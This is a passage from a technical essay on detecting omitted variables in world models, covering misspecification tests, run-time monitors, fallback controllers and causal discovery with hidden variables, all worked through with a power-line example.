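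This method's weakness is that the instrument may be correlated with the missing variable. In the power-line example, an instrument V gives an estimate of 1 + Cov(V, Z)/Cov(V, X). If this ratio is 0.6, both estimates are 1.6 and Hausman's test detects no discrepancy.

### Instruments that share a bias

An analyst with more instruments than effects to estimate can check whether the instruments give consistent estimates. Denis Sargan introduced a test for this in 1958, and Lars Peter Hansen generalised it in 1982 as the J test. The null hypothesis is that none of the instruments is correlated with the error, which is everything other than load that affects temperature. The analyst estimates the effect using all the instruments, then regresses the residuals on the instruments. In Sargan's version, J is the number of records times the share of the residuals' variance that this regression explains.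 With only one instrument for one effect, J is always zero, so the test can't detect an invalid instrument.

Suppose the company uses electricity consumption in two neighbouring districts as its instruments. Consumption elsewhere cannot heat this line, and it rises and falls with the line's own load because people in all the districts keep similar hours. This argument sounds convincing, but the districts also have the same weather. Let each district's consumption have a variance of 1, a correlation of 0.5 with load and a correlation of 0.3 with air heat. Each instrument then gives an estimate of

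Cov(V, Y) / Cov(V, X) = (0.5 + 0.3) / 0.5 = 1.6.

The residuals Y − 1.6X have a covariance of 0.8 − 1.6 × 0.5 = 0 with both instruments, so the J test rejects in only 5% of samples. Hausman's test does not reject either, because least squares also gives 1.6. The company's three estimates agree and its model passes both tests, but the slope is still wrong because the weather biases all three estimates by the same amount.

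If the company adds the factory's maintenance schedule as a third instrument, the J test will reject once there are enough records, because the schedule implies an effect of 1.0. The test does not show which instruments are invalid, and if the company went by the majority, it would discard the only valid one.

### How many faults a test can find

Freedman (2009) argues in *Diagnostics Cannot Have Much Power Against General Alternatives* that no test can have good power against every fault, and that diagnostics have little power unless the analyst can narrowly define what might be wrong. Freedman's theorems concern very basic assumptions, such as that a distribution is continuous, that observations are independent, or that independent observations all come from the same distribution.

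A simple example shows why continuity is hard to test. If we draw a billion values from a continuous distribution and then sample at random from that list, the new distribution is not continuous, because it has only a billion possible values. But a sample of 1,000 from it will contain a repeated value only about once in 2,000 attempts, and otherwise it looks exactly like a sample from the original distribution. So a test that rejects the original distribution 5% of the time will, on average over such lists, reject the new one hardly more often.

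Undetectable dependence matters more for a world model. Suppose a power line's coating affects the line's temperature and stayed in good condition throughout the recorded period. Every recorded temperature depended on the coating, but because its condition never changed, the records may look like independent observations. If the coating deteriorates, the model's predictions will fail, and no diagnostic applied to the old records could have detected the problem. Freedman concludes that specification errors will be hard to resolve without "external calibration", and that causal inference from models is even more problematic.

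Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, puts numbers on a similar limit. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether data come from a specified distribution. The true distribution may depart from it in infinitely many directions. Its centre may be elsewhere, its tails may be heavier, or it may have small bumps in any number of places. Two directions are *orthogonal* if the patterns they describe are uncorrelated. Janssen proved that for any test with level α, and departures of size up to K,

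sum of (power − α)² over orthogonal directions ≤ α(1 − α)(e^(K²) − 1).

With a level of 5% and K = 2, the best one-sided test for a single direction would detect a departure of this size in 64% of samples. The right-hand side of the inequality is then 2.55. Each direction in which a test has at least 50% power contributes at least 0.45², or 0.2025, to the sum, so no test can have that much power in more than 12 directions.

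More data does not raise this maximum, because K measures the size of a departure relative to the precision of the data. A fixed departure counts as larger when there are more records, so a test may eventually detect it, but the limit of 12 then applies to smaller departures. Janssen gives the example of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the observed and assumed shares of data below each value. It has some power in every direction but is mainly sensitive to shifts in the median. Janssen's later paper, *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, finds that the best attainable power over many directions at once becomes flat compared with that of a test designed for a single direction.

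Janssen advises statisticians to find out which directions the tests in their software favour and to choose a test that suits the purpose of the experiment. Simulations in *A Simple and Powerful Diagnostic Test for Binary Choice Models* (2026) show how much this choice can matter for models of yes-or-no outcomes. With 1,000 observations, White's information matrix test had power of 0.06 and 0.16 in two comparisons, while a new test based on the most extreme observations had 0.17 and 0.51. With 5,000 observations, White's test had more power, because it uses the middle of the sample and benefits more from extra data. An engineer worried about rare, very hot afternoons has a reason to start with a test of the extremes.

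### The case for systematic testing

The philosopher Deborah Mayo and the econometrician Aris Spanos accept that choosing a test means choosing which departures from a model's assumptions to look for, and they argue that analysts should therefore check those assumptions more systematically. In *Methodology in Practice* (2004), they imagine an economist who uses a secret variable to predict the US population from 1955 to 1989. The regression explains 99.5% of the variance and the slope is 79.5 standard errors from zero, but the variable is unrelated to population.

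A simple test for this problem counts *runs*, which are unbroken sequences of rises or falls from one residual to the next. If the 35 residuals were random, there should be about 23 runs. There are 18, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. The residuals are therefore probably not random, and the figure of 79.5 standard errors means little because its calculation assumed that they were.

Mayo and Spanos list five assumptions of a linear regression with Gaussian noise: outcomes are Gaussian at each value of the explanatory variables, their mean is linear in those variables, their variance is constant, the observations are independent, and the parameters do not change over time. An analyst can check each for violations. Spanos (2000) argues that such testing is a legitimate use of the data, though critics sometimes dismiss it as data mining. Spanos (2018), in *Mis-Specification Testing in Retrospect*,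 criticises economists who prefer to make weak assumptions and rely on large samples.

This is a good reply to anyone who takes Freedman's argument as a reason not to test. Tests with limited power can still catch common and serious errors, as the population example shows. But the list of assumptions is short partly because it covers only the recorded variables. Spanos acknowledges that the list does not include the claim that all relevant variables are in the model (*Revisiting the omitted variables argument*, 2006). He distinguishes *statistical adequacy*, meaning that the probabilistic assumptions hold for the recorded data, from *substantive adequacy*, meaning that the model has the right variables and causal links. If successive records are independent, the company's model satisfies all five assumptions exactly, so it is statistically adequate even though its slope is wrong.

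In Spanos's framework, an analyst can test for a confounder only after someone has proposed it and recorded data on it. The analyst then adds the variable to the model, checks that the enlarged model is statistically adequate, and tests whether the variable's coefficient is zero. If its data included air temperature, the company would find its mistake easily.

The order of these steps matters. If a model lacks a trend it needs, any variable with a trend is likely to look significant because it stands in for the missing one. An analyst searching for omitted variables would then add irrelevant ones. Spanos also thinks that if an analyst has tried many specifications of the recorded variables and none passes, there is a good chance that an important factor is missing, and the form of the failure may suggest what it is. But this works only when the omission affects the pattern of the recorded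 data, which the missing air heat does not.

### After a rejection

When a model fails a test, at least one of the assumptions behind the prediction is false, but the result does not show which. As Spanos puts it, if a theory and a statistical model together imply an observation that does not occur, then the theory or the statistical model is wrong. An analyst can blame the theory only after establishing separately that the statistical model is adequate. The runs test is similarly ambiguous, because too few runs may mean that the errors depend on each other or that their distribution changes over time.

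When a test rejects a model, analysts often adopt the alternative the test was designed to detect. In the population example, the Durbin–Watson test, which measures the correlation between successive residuals, rejects the model at the 2% level. The usual repair is to let each error depend on the previous one. The repaired model passes a second Durbin–Watson test and explains 99.6% of the variance, but its slope is still 51 standard errors from zero even though the two series are unrelated. Mayo and Spanos point out that the second test could not have revealed other forms of dependence, because it assumed the rest of the repaired model was correct.

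A repair can even make the causal error larger. Suppose the average air heat at load X is 0.6X + 0.2(X² − 1), so it rises faster at high loads. With enough data, RESET now correctly rejects the company's linear model. If an engineer adds X², the new model will fit Y = 1.6X + 0.2(X² − 1) and pass the test. The old model predicted that cutting the load from 2 to 1 would cool the line by 1.6, while the repaired one predicts 2.2. The true effect is still 1.0, because the curvature comes from the weather.

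Repairing a model also affects the statistics reported afterwards. The usual formulas for p-values and confidence intervals assume that the analyst chose the model before looking at the data. If a test detects a certain kind of wrong model 80% of the time and an analyst tries ten such models, there is an 89% chance that at least one passes, assuming the results are independent. A reader commenting on *Intro to Misspecification Testing* (2012), a post on Mayo's blog, objected that preliminary model checks invalidate the properties of later tests for this sort of reason.

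The objection is most serious when the outcome of a test determines which estimate the analyst reports. Suppose the factory is small, and its maintenance schedule has a correlation of only 0.1 with load. With 1,000 records, Hausman's test rejects in only about three samples out of ten. In the other seven, a company that uses least squares whenever the test doesn't reject will report a slope of about 1.6, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.52 to 1.68. Such an interval almost never contains the true effect of 1.0, so the company would be safer reporting the much wider interval from the instrument.

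Fresh data can help with some of these problems. An engineer can repair the model on one set of records and test it on another, so that a model doesn't pass merely because the engineer tried ten and kept the one that happened to fit the first set best.

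## Residuals and run-time monitoring

A misspecification test reduces the residuals to one statistic. Engineers can also plot the residuals against time, place or any other recorded variable. A pattern means that something the model treats as noise is partly predictable, which may be the first sign of an omitted variable. A *run-time monitor*, a program that checks during operation whether observations still fit the world model, can use new residuals to look for omissions that had no effect on the old records.

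### Patterns in the residuals

Plotting the power company's residuals against load reveals nothing, because with Gaussian variables the two are independent. But the records also have an order, and hot weather lasts for hours. The residual is W + noise, where W, the air heat that load does not predict, has a variance of 0.64 and the noise has a variance of 1. Suppose W has a correlation of 0.9 with its own value an hour later, while the noise is new every hour. The correlation between successive residuals, called their *autocorrelation*, is then

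0.64 × 0.9 / 1.64 = 0.35.

With 100 hourly records and independent noise, an autocorrelation above about 0.2 would be unusual, so the company could tell from the 0.35 that its model lacks something persistent. It still wouldn't know that its slope is wrong, because wind that is equally persistent but unrelated to load could produce the same autocorrelation and leave the slope correct.

Other patterns suggest other kinds of omission. Drift, a gradual change in the average residual, suggests that something is accumulating or wearing out, such as the line's coating, though it could also mean that the thermometer is ageing. If the residuals scatter more widely at high loads, an omitted variable may be changing how strongly load acts, as the wind did in the example for White's test. Residuals that cluster around two values suggest an unrecorded switch, perhaps a neighbouring line that is sometimes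 live. Large residuals concentrated at one pylon suggest a local cause. Someone who knows the line can use these hints, but each has several possible explanations.

A *posterior predictive check* makes the search more systematic. The analyst fits a Bayesian model and draws many sets of parameter values from the resulting probability distribution. For each set, the analyst simulates a complete batch of records and computes a chosen feature. If the feature's value in the real records is far outside the simulated range, the model cannot reproduce it. With 100 records, the company's model would produce autocorrelations mostly between −0.2 and 0.2, so the real value of 0.35 would stand out. The simulations would match the real correlation between load and temperature, because the analyst had already fitted the model to it. Because the check uses the same data for fitting and testing, it is less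 likely to reveal a problem with features that the model was fitted to match.

### The discrepancy term

An analyst who finds a pattern but cannot explain it can still include it in the model. In 2001 Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed adding a *discrepancy*, a function that represents the systematic difference between a simulator and reality. The slides *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015) apply it to a "simple machine":

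z = βx + δ(x) + ε.

Here x is the effort put into the machine, z is the measured output, β is the machine's efficiency, δ is the discrepancy and ε is measurement error. Kennedy and O'Hagan modelled δ as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends a discrepancy term when the residuals of a calibrated model form a smooth or correlated pattern.

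The discrepancy term can correct forecasts without anyone identifying what is missing, but it cannot separate the physical parameter from the omission. If the power company writes Y = βX + δ(X) + noise, its records determine only the sum of the first two terms, which is 1.6X. The true combination, β = 1 and δ(X) = 0.6X, fits exactly as well as β = 1.6 with no discrepancy or β = 0 with δ(X) = 1.6X. The analyst has to choose between them using prior beliefs. A zero-mean Gaussian process prior on δ favours small discrepancies, so here it would favour the wrong answer, β = 1.6.

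Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) fitted a linear model to a simple machine, leaving out the effort lost to friction. When they ignored this discrepancy, their estimate of the machine's efficiency was biased and overconfident. With a Gaussian process for the discrepancy, predictions within the range of the data were correct, but they recovered the true efficiency only when the discrepancy had a realistic prior. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) interprets this to mean that analysts can reduce the bias only if they know the form of the discrepancy in advance. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) starts from the fact that the distribution of the observed data generally does not determine a unique parameter value. *Process Optimization Under Uncertainty for Improving the Bond Quality of Polymer Filaments*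 (2026) warns that the parameters and the discrepancy are hard to tell apart when data are scarce and prior knowledge is vague.

Results are better when the analyst can build physics into the prior. In *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022), researchers simulated blood pressure with a three-part model of the arteries, then fitted a two-part model to the simulated data. As the effect of the missing part grew, the estimated resistance of the arteries moved further from its true value, and the fit overestimated the noise by more. Once the researchers added a discrepancy term, the range of plausible values always included the true value.

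A safety proof should not treat the discrepancy term as a mechanism. *Discussion*, in the documentation for the statistical software package mogp-emulator, explains that the term has no "true" value and is a simple stand-in for something extremely complex. If a controller cuts the load by one unit, a model that predicts with the sum of both terms forecasts 1.6 units of cooling, however it divides the 1.6 between them.

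### Neptune, Vulcan and the ozone hole

Astronomers in the 1840s knew that Uranus was deviating from the orbit predicted by Newton's law of gravity. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. On September 23, 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of Le Verrier's position. Astronomers could use the residuals to locate the planet because a trusted law related each deviation to the direction and strength of a pull. The residuals still left much about the planet undetermined. Le Verrier calculated an orbit about 36 times as large as the Earth's, but the true figure is 30.

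In 1859 Le Verrier found another discrepancy. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun was advancing 38 arcseconds per century faster than he could explain. Later astronomers revised the figure to 43. He again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer reported seeing a planet cross the Sun, and observers searched for decades for this planet, named Vulcan, but it does not exist. In November 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity accounted for the 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

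Le Verrier explained the residuals in the orbits of both Uranus and Mercury by proposing an unseen planet. He could not have learned from the residuals that Mercury's case was different, because they can usually be eliminated by choosing a suitable mass and orbit for the proposed planet. Neptune became credible when astronomers saw it through a telescope. In a world model, Neptune corresponds to a missing variable, while Mercury's orbit required a change in the equations that connect the existing variables.

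An unmodelled chemical pathway caused the Antarctic ozone hole. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen from about 300 Dobson units, a measure of the total ozone overhead, to about 200. Atmospheric models included ozone and the chlorine from industrial gases, but they contained only reactions between gases and predicted much smaller losses. The missing reactions take place on the surfaces of icy clouds in the polar winter and convert inactive chlorine compounds into forms that destroy ozone when sunlight returns in spring. The residual alone did not establish that these reactions were the cause, and other scientists blamed air currents or solar activity. Research flights in 1987 then found high levels of chlorine monoxide where ozone was low.

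Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters, who worked on NASA's satellite ozone data, have said that the software flagged readings below 180 units as suspect but kept them, contrary to the common story that it discarded them as errors for years. By their account, the team noticed the flags accumulating over Antarctica in 1984, but a ground instrument at the South Pole showed normal levels. That instrument later turned out to be wrong. The team was preparing to present its finding when the British paper appeared. The monitor had worked, but the team took months to decide whether the fault lay in the sensor or in their understanding of the atmosphere.

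### How long an alarm takes

*Sequential change detection* is the problem of deciding after every new observation whether a process has changed. Suppose an engineer divides each residual by its standard deviation. The results average 0 while the model fits, and 0.5 after an unmodelled cause starts acting. The engineer gives each residual r a score of 0.5r − 0.125, which is the logarithm of how much more probable r is after the change than before. The average score is −0.125 before the change and +0.125 after.

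E. S. Page's CUSUM method, from 1954, adds up the scores, resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when it crosses a threshold. A threshold of ln(10,000), or 9.21, guarantees that false alarms are on average at least 10,000 observations apart. After the change, the total rises by 0.125 per observation, so

delay ≈ ln(10,000) / 0.125 ≈ 74 observations.

This threshold is conservative. An engineer who tuned it to exactly one false alarm per 10,000 observations could reduce the delay to about 50 observations. The delay depends much more on the size of the shift than on the false-alarm rate. Halving the shift to a quarter of a standard deviation quadruples the delay to about 295 observations, while making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 18. *Assured autonomy* (2025) advises operators to explicitly trade off missed detections, false alarms, delay and human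 reviewers' workload when setting thresholds.

For the power line, monitoring can succeed where analysis of the old records failed, because the company's forecasts go wrong once a controller sets the load without regard to the weather. The line's temperature at load X then averages X instead of 1.6X, with a variance of 2 instead of 1.64. The score of a monitor designed for this change rises by 0.12 per observation on average, triggering an alarm after about 77 observations.

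The 77 observations have to be independent. Readings taken a minute apart on the same hot afternoon share the same weather, so 77 of them provide far less evidence than 77 readings from different days. The line may also overheat on the first hot afternoon, before enough independent readings have accumulated.

The engineer in this calculation also knew what the change would look like, which *conformal test martingales* don't require. The monitor gives each observation a strangeness score, such as the size of its residual, and computes the share of observations so far that are at least as strange. If the observations are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order is equally probable, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets at fair odds that small shares will be too common. If the observations are exchangeable, the chance that the gambler's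 wealth ever reaches 10,000 dollars is at most 1 in 10,000, so reaching it is strong evidence of a change. But hot afternoons tend to follow one another, which breaks exchangeability even if nothing is wrong.

### Monitors for a model that omits wind

Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) avoid this assumption in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* by betting directly against a world model's predictions. In their running example, an agent moves left or right along a row of cells. The model assumes that each move has between a 65% and 85% chance of success, and that the agent slips the other way when a move fails. The model omits a wind blowing to the right, which makes rightward moves succeed 95% of the time and leftward moves 55%.

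Suppose a gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.1 after each successful rightward move and by 0.4 after each failed one. At the highest success probability the model allows, 0.85, the expected factor is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the gambler has no advantage if the model is right. In the wind, the logarithm of wealth grows by about 0.045 per move, and wealth passes 20 times the initial stake after about 67 rightward moves. If an alarm is set at that level, the chance that it ever goes off when the model is right is at most 5%.

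Kurečka and colleagues then compared monitors in a row of 13 cells where an agent usually tries to move left. An ideal monitor, given information about the wind in advance, needed about 130 moves. A monitor that estimated the probabilities separately for each cell needed about 2,100, because it had to estimate the same wind's effect again in every cell. A monitor given the cells' coordinates could combine evidence from the whole row and needed about 350.

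A monitor designed in 2025 uses only the probability that the model assigned to each outcome. If the agent moves left and right equally often, this monitor never detects the wind. The model assigns slips a probability of 25%, but they happen on 45% of leftward moves and 5% of rightward moves. These rates average 25%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated even though it is wrong about both directions.

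Kurečka and colleagues tested their monitor on 925 cases in 23 environments, with runs of 10,000 steps. It missed 5.0% of the runs in which an ideal monitor raised an alarm, while the score-based and cell-by-cell alternatives missed 15.8% and 21.5%. In the windy environments, adding coordinates nearly doubled the number of runs in which their monitor detected the wind. This is good evidence that the choice of features matters, but the researchers knew that wind pushes in one direction and could choose a suitable feature. Someone who has not thought of wind may not think to record the direction of the errors.

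### Deriving a monitor from a safety proof

Statistical monitors test for evidence that the model is wrong. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) instead starts from a safety proof for a model that combines a controller's decisions with equations for the physics, and derives what a monitor must check for the proof to apply to the real system. The monitor must check that the model could have moved from the last measured state to the present one. A theorem prover turns this condition into arithmetic that a computer can check during operation.

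Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. The level is x, the maximum is m, and a controller chooses a flow f at least once every ε seconds. The pipes carry at most one litre per second in either direction. The main conditions are

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε and new level = x + f × elapsed time.

ModelPlex produces three monitors. The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valves, and the model monitor checks that the measured level has changed as the equations predict. The prediction monitor checks whether the tank could overflow before the next decision if its behaviour deviates from the equations by up to a stated amount. Mitsch and Platzer proved that if the model monitor's condition holds between every pair of successive measurements, the system is safe at each measurement. Monitoring only for an overflow would detect the accident too late to prevent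 it.

Suppose a tank holds 10 litres and contains 9.5, and its controller acts once a second. The model permits an inflow of 0.5 litres per second. If the modellers forgot about rain, which adds another 0.2 litres per second, the total after one second is 10.2 litres and the tank overflows. The model monitor detects the discrepancy only after the overflow. A prediction monitor that allowed for a deviation of 0.2 litres per second would have prevented the overflow by limiting the inflow to 0.3. If it had allowed for only 0.1, it would have permitted an inflow of 0.4, and the tank would still have overflowed.

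Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no guarantee is possible if reality can differ arbitrarily from the model. The engineer therefore has to supply a limit on the effect of whatever is missing, as in sensitivity analysis. But the more generous the limit, the emptier the controller must keep the tank. The model monitor requires the same kind of compromise. Checking against exact equations would trigger the fallback constantly, so Mitsch and Platzer allow for sensor error and disturbances, but the monitor then misses any omission whose effect stays within that allowance. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose state the sensors measure only partly.

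The monitor compares only the variables that matter to the model and its safety property. Mitsch and Platzer note that the temperature of the water in the tank may change arbitrarily without affecting the result. This is correct for a proof about overflow, but someone bathing in the tank could be scalded without any monitor raising an alarm.

### What monitors miss

A monitor cannot respond to something that affects none of its sensors. When the power line's controller cools the line by cutting off a hospital, the load and temperature readings all match the model's predictions. Adding uncertainty estimates to the model would not help, because better calibration cannot reveal a hazard outside the hypotheses the model represents (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*).

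Even if a sensor records the relevant information, the monitor may lose it. Monitors for camera images usually work on a list of numbers that a neural network computes from each image. If a toddler on a scooter and an adult on foot produce nearly the same numbers, no alarm threshold will separate them. Engineers can't easily rule this out beforehand, because they can test the network only on kinds of novelty they already know about.

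Dormant mechanisms leave no residuals. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that has trained mainly in one corridor and discovers a promising shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it. Delgrange proposes continuously estimating how reliable the model is in each region, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified because the robot has rarely been there. The paper doesn't test this proposal experimentally, but the method has the advantage that nobody needs to anticipate the forklifts. It would not help if forklifts later began using the familiar corridor.

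Finally, harm may occur before the monitor raises an alarm. At ten readings per second, a delay of 74 observations is 7.4 seconds, during which a car on a motorway travels about 200 metres. With one independent reading per day, the same delay is more than ten weeks. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore asks developers to specify, for each condition they monitor, which assumption it protects, what threshold counts as a violation, how soon the system must respond and who has authority to resolve the problem. It also warns that monitors themselves fail, for example because their data is stale or operators receive too many alerts.

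### What a fallback controller needs

An alarm prevents harm only if a safe response follows. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the *Simplex* architecture, in which a simpler verified controller takes over from a high-performance one when safety is threatened. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex with Simplex and notes that ModelPlex checks the physics as well as the controller's commands. People dispute whether a guarantee that depends on such a switch is still a guarantee, but the engineering requirements are fairly clear.

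The fallback must not depend on the assumption that has just failed. If it used the company's slope of 1.6 to decide how much load to cut, it would leave the line too hot, just as the original controller did. A better fallback would keep cutting the load until the thermometer read below the ceiling. It would work whatever the slope, as long as cutting the load cools the line and enough load remains to cut.

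The fallback also needs time to take effect. If the line cools slowly, the fallback has to start before the temperature reaches the ceiling, and how early depends on how fast the line could heat up in the meantime. This again requires a bound on unmodelled heating. Without such a bound, Mitsch and Platzer's method can still detect deviations when measurements are taken, but switching to the fallback then only reduces the risk as early as possible and doesn't guarantee safety.

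A monitor and its fallback can also fail together if they share components. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, warns that a failure in sensing, modelling or timing can defeat both the check that permits an action and the fallback. If the thermometer reads too low, the monitor raises no alarm, and a fallback that uses the same thermometer would stop cutting too early. A separate thermometer would help with this fault, but not if the summer heat biased both equally.

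Some systems fall back on an action that nobody has verified for the situation. The driving system in *AutoAgent0* (2026) checks candidate recovery manoeuvres before executing them, and brakes if none passes. The braking does not have to pass the check, so it lacks the same assurance. Braking is usually a sensible default, but it could cause a collision if another vehicle is close behind.

Even the safe default is hard to define for a power grid, because both overheating and disconnection can hurt people. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes a fallback that rotates power cuts among customers and exempts clinics and elevators, and recommends that operators validate it through drills and simulation before deployment. A drill could reveal that a hospital is missing from the exemptions if someone from the hospital takes part.

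## Causal discovery with hidden variables

*Causal discovery* works out which causal graphs could have produced a table of data, whereas a run-time monitor compares a finished model with new observations. Some causal discovery methods allow for hidden common causes. If the table has the right columns, these methods can show that two recorded variables share an unrecorded cause.

### How a graph implies independences

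Two variables are independent if knowing one doesn't help to predict the other. They are *conditionally independent* given a third variable if this holds among cases that have the same value of the third.

A causal graph implies which variables are independent, and under what conditions, through three arrangements of arrows. In a chain, load heats a power line and the heat makes it sag. Load and sag are associated, but among hours with the same line temperature, load gives no further information about sag. In a fork, a higher air temperature raises the load on two lines, so their loads are associated, but not among hours with the same air temperature. In a *collider*, load and wind both affect line temperature. They may be independent overall, but they become associated among hours with the same line temperature, because a line that stays cool under a heavy load is probably in the wind.

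*Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (2024) describes conditional independences as the most basic constraint that a causal graph places on observational data. It gives the first efficient algorithm for listing those implied by a graph with hidden variables. An engineer can test an existing world model by checking the listed independences against the records. If the records contradict one, the graph lacks an arrow or a common cause.

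A graph can pass this check and still omit a common cause. Suppose the power company adds a column for sag, so that its graph runs from load to temperature to sag. The graph implies one independence, between load and sag given temperature. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) shows that this independence still holds when the first two variables in such a chain have a hidden common cause. The company's graph therefore passes, even though its slope is still 1.6 instead of 1.0.

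### The FCI algorithm

To infer a graph from independences, we also need to assume *faithfulness*, which means that every independence in the data follows from the graph and none arises because two effects happen to cancel.

The best-known algorithm that allows hidden common causes is FCI, short for Fast Causal Inference. *Online Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* (2019) sets out an idealised version that always gets correct answers about independence:

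1. Join every pair of recorded variables with an edge.
2. For each pair, look for a set of other recorded variables, possibly empty, given which the two are independent. If there is one, remove the edge and remember the set.
3. Find variables a, b and c such that edges join b to both a and c, but no edge joins a to c. If b was not in the set that separated a from c, then b is a collider, so draw arrowheads into b from both sides.
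4. Apply further rules to settle as many of the remaining edge ends as possible.

Hidden variables make the second step slow. *Comparative Benchmarking of Causal Discovery Techniques* (2017) explains that searching for separating sets among the pair's immediate neighbours is no longer enough, and that FCI's running time can grow exponentially. *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (2011) proposes RFCI, a much faster version that skips some of the tests and gives a slightly less informative answer.

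The output has a mark at each end of every edge. On an edge between X and Y, an arrowhead at X means X does not cause Y. A plain end at X means X causes Y, perhaps through other variables, and a circle at X means the data don't determine whether X causes Y. If both ends have arrowheads, written X ↔ Y, neither variable causes the other. Since they stay associated no matter which recorded variables we hold fixed, they must have a hidden common cause.

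Spirtes, Meek and Richardson state in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (2013, first appeared in 1995) that FCI almost certainly gives correct information in the limit of unlimited data if its assumptions hold. They also show how to reinterpret its output when the records cover only a selected group of cases, although the output then usually reveals less.

### Two variables compared with four

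Suppose the loads X and Y on two power lines in neighbouring districts rise and fall together. Given only these two variables, FCI returns an edge with a circle at each end. Ni explains why no method could do better without restricting how causes work. Drawing X from its marginal distribution, then Y from its conditional distribution given X, exactly reproduces any joint distribution of two variables, with X as a cause of Y and nothing hidden. The same procedure works with X and Y swapped.

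Now add two columns. A is the working schedule of a factory in the first district, and B is the timetable of a tram depot in the second. Neither is related to the other or to the weather. Let H be the air heat, which nobody records, and suppose that

X = A + H + noise and Y = B + H + noise,

where every term on the right has variance 1. X and Y then have a correlation of 0.33. A has a correlation of 0.58 with X, and so does B with Y. The correlations of A with Y, B with X and A with B are all zero.

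FCI removes the edges A–Y, B–X and A–B, each with an empty separating set, which leaves A–X–Y–B. Since the set separating A from Y does not include X, X is a collider, and the edges from A and Y both get arrowheads at X. By the same reasoning, the edges from X and B both get arrowheads at Y. The edge between X and Y now has an arrowhead at each end, so the two loads have a hidden common cause.

The argument also works without the algorithm. If the first load drove the second, the second would correlate with the factory's schedule. If the second drove the first, the first would correlate with the tram timetable. The data show neither correlation, but the loads are still correlated with each other. An analyst can conclude that the loads share a hidden cause without thinking of the weather, but only if someone has recorded two variables that each affect one load and not the other.

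FCI is less helpful with the company's original problem, because load actually heats the line. Suppose again that the factory's schedule has a correlation of 0.5 with load. The schedule is then also correlated with line temperature, and holding load fixed changes that correlation to −0.27, because at a given load the weather is more likely to be mild when the factory is running. FCI therefore draws an edge between the factory and line temperature, and finds no hidden cause of load and temperature. An engineer who knows that the factory can heat the line only through its load would realise that this edge is spurious and that something hidden connects load with temperature. Hausman's test relies on the same knowledge about the factory.

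### Constraints other than independence

A hidden variable can also force numerical relationships on the data that are not independences. The oldest are *tetrad constraints*, which Charles Spearman used in the early twentieth century to argue for a general factor of intelligence. Suppose one hidden cause H with variance 1 affects the loads in four districts, so that each load equals λH plus its own noise, with a different λ in each district. The covariance of any two loads is then the product of their two λs, and

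c₁₂ × c₃₄ = c₁₃ × c₂₄,

where c₁₂ is the covariance of the first and second loads. If the four λs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the left side is 2 × 12 and the right side is 3 × 8. FCI finds nothing to remove here, because every pair of loads remains associated whatever we hold fixed. A recorded common cause could produce the same equality. If the first district's load drove the other three, however, those three would be independent given the first. The method requires linear effects, separate noise for each load and no direct effects between districts.

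*Verma's constraint*, which Thomas Verma and Pearl described in 1990, can distinguish a hidden common cause from a direct effect. Suppose a doctor gives a first treatment A, which affects a symptom B. The symptom determines a second dose C, which affects recovery D. The patient's general health U, which nobody records, affects both the symptom and recovery:

B = A + U + noise, C = B + noise, D = C + U + noise.

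With A, U and each noise term at variance 1, a regression of recovery on the other three recorded variables gives D = C + 0.5B − 0.5A. The first treatment seems to harm recovery directly, and no conditional independence contradicts this. But the symptom averages a among patients whose first treatment was a. If we average the regression over the symptoms that follow each first treatment, the terms 0.5a and −0.5a cancel. In general, the sum

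Σ P(d | a, b, c) × P(b | a), taken over all values of b,

is the same for every a if the first treatment has no direct effect on recovery. An analyst who finds this equality has a reason to delete the arrow from A to D and put a hidden cause of B and D in its place. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *On the Testable Implications of Causal Models with Hidden Variables*, describe how to find such constraints for a given graph. They hold for any kind of variable, but the analyst has to know much of the graph already and assume that the equality is not a coincidence.

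*On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables* (Pearl, 2013), which first appeared in 1995, derives an inequality for instruments. Let Z be an instrument for the effect of X on Y, with any amount of hidden confounding between X and Y. This model implies no independences among the three. It does imply that for each value x,

Σ max P(x, y | z) ≤ 1,

where the maximum is over z and the sum is over y. Suppose researchers offer a drug to half of their patients at random. Of those with an offer, 80% take the drug and recover. Of those without one, 60% get hold of the drug anyway and do not recover. The two shares add up to 1.4. If the offer matters only through the drug, each patient either would recover on the drug or would not, and because the offers were random, both groups contain the same mix. At least 80% of patients would then recover on the drug and at least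 60% would not, which is impossible. The offer must affect recovery by some other route, or it was not really random.

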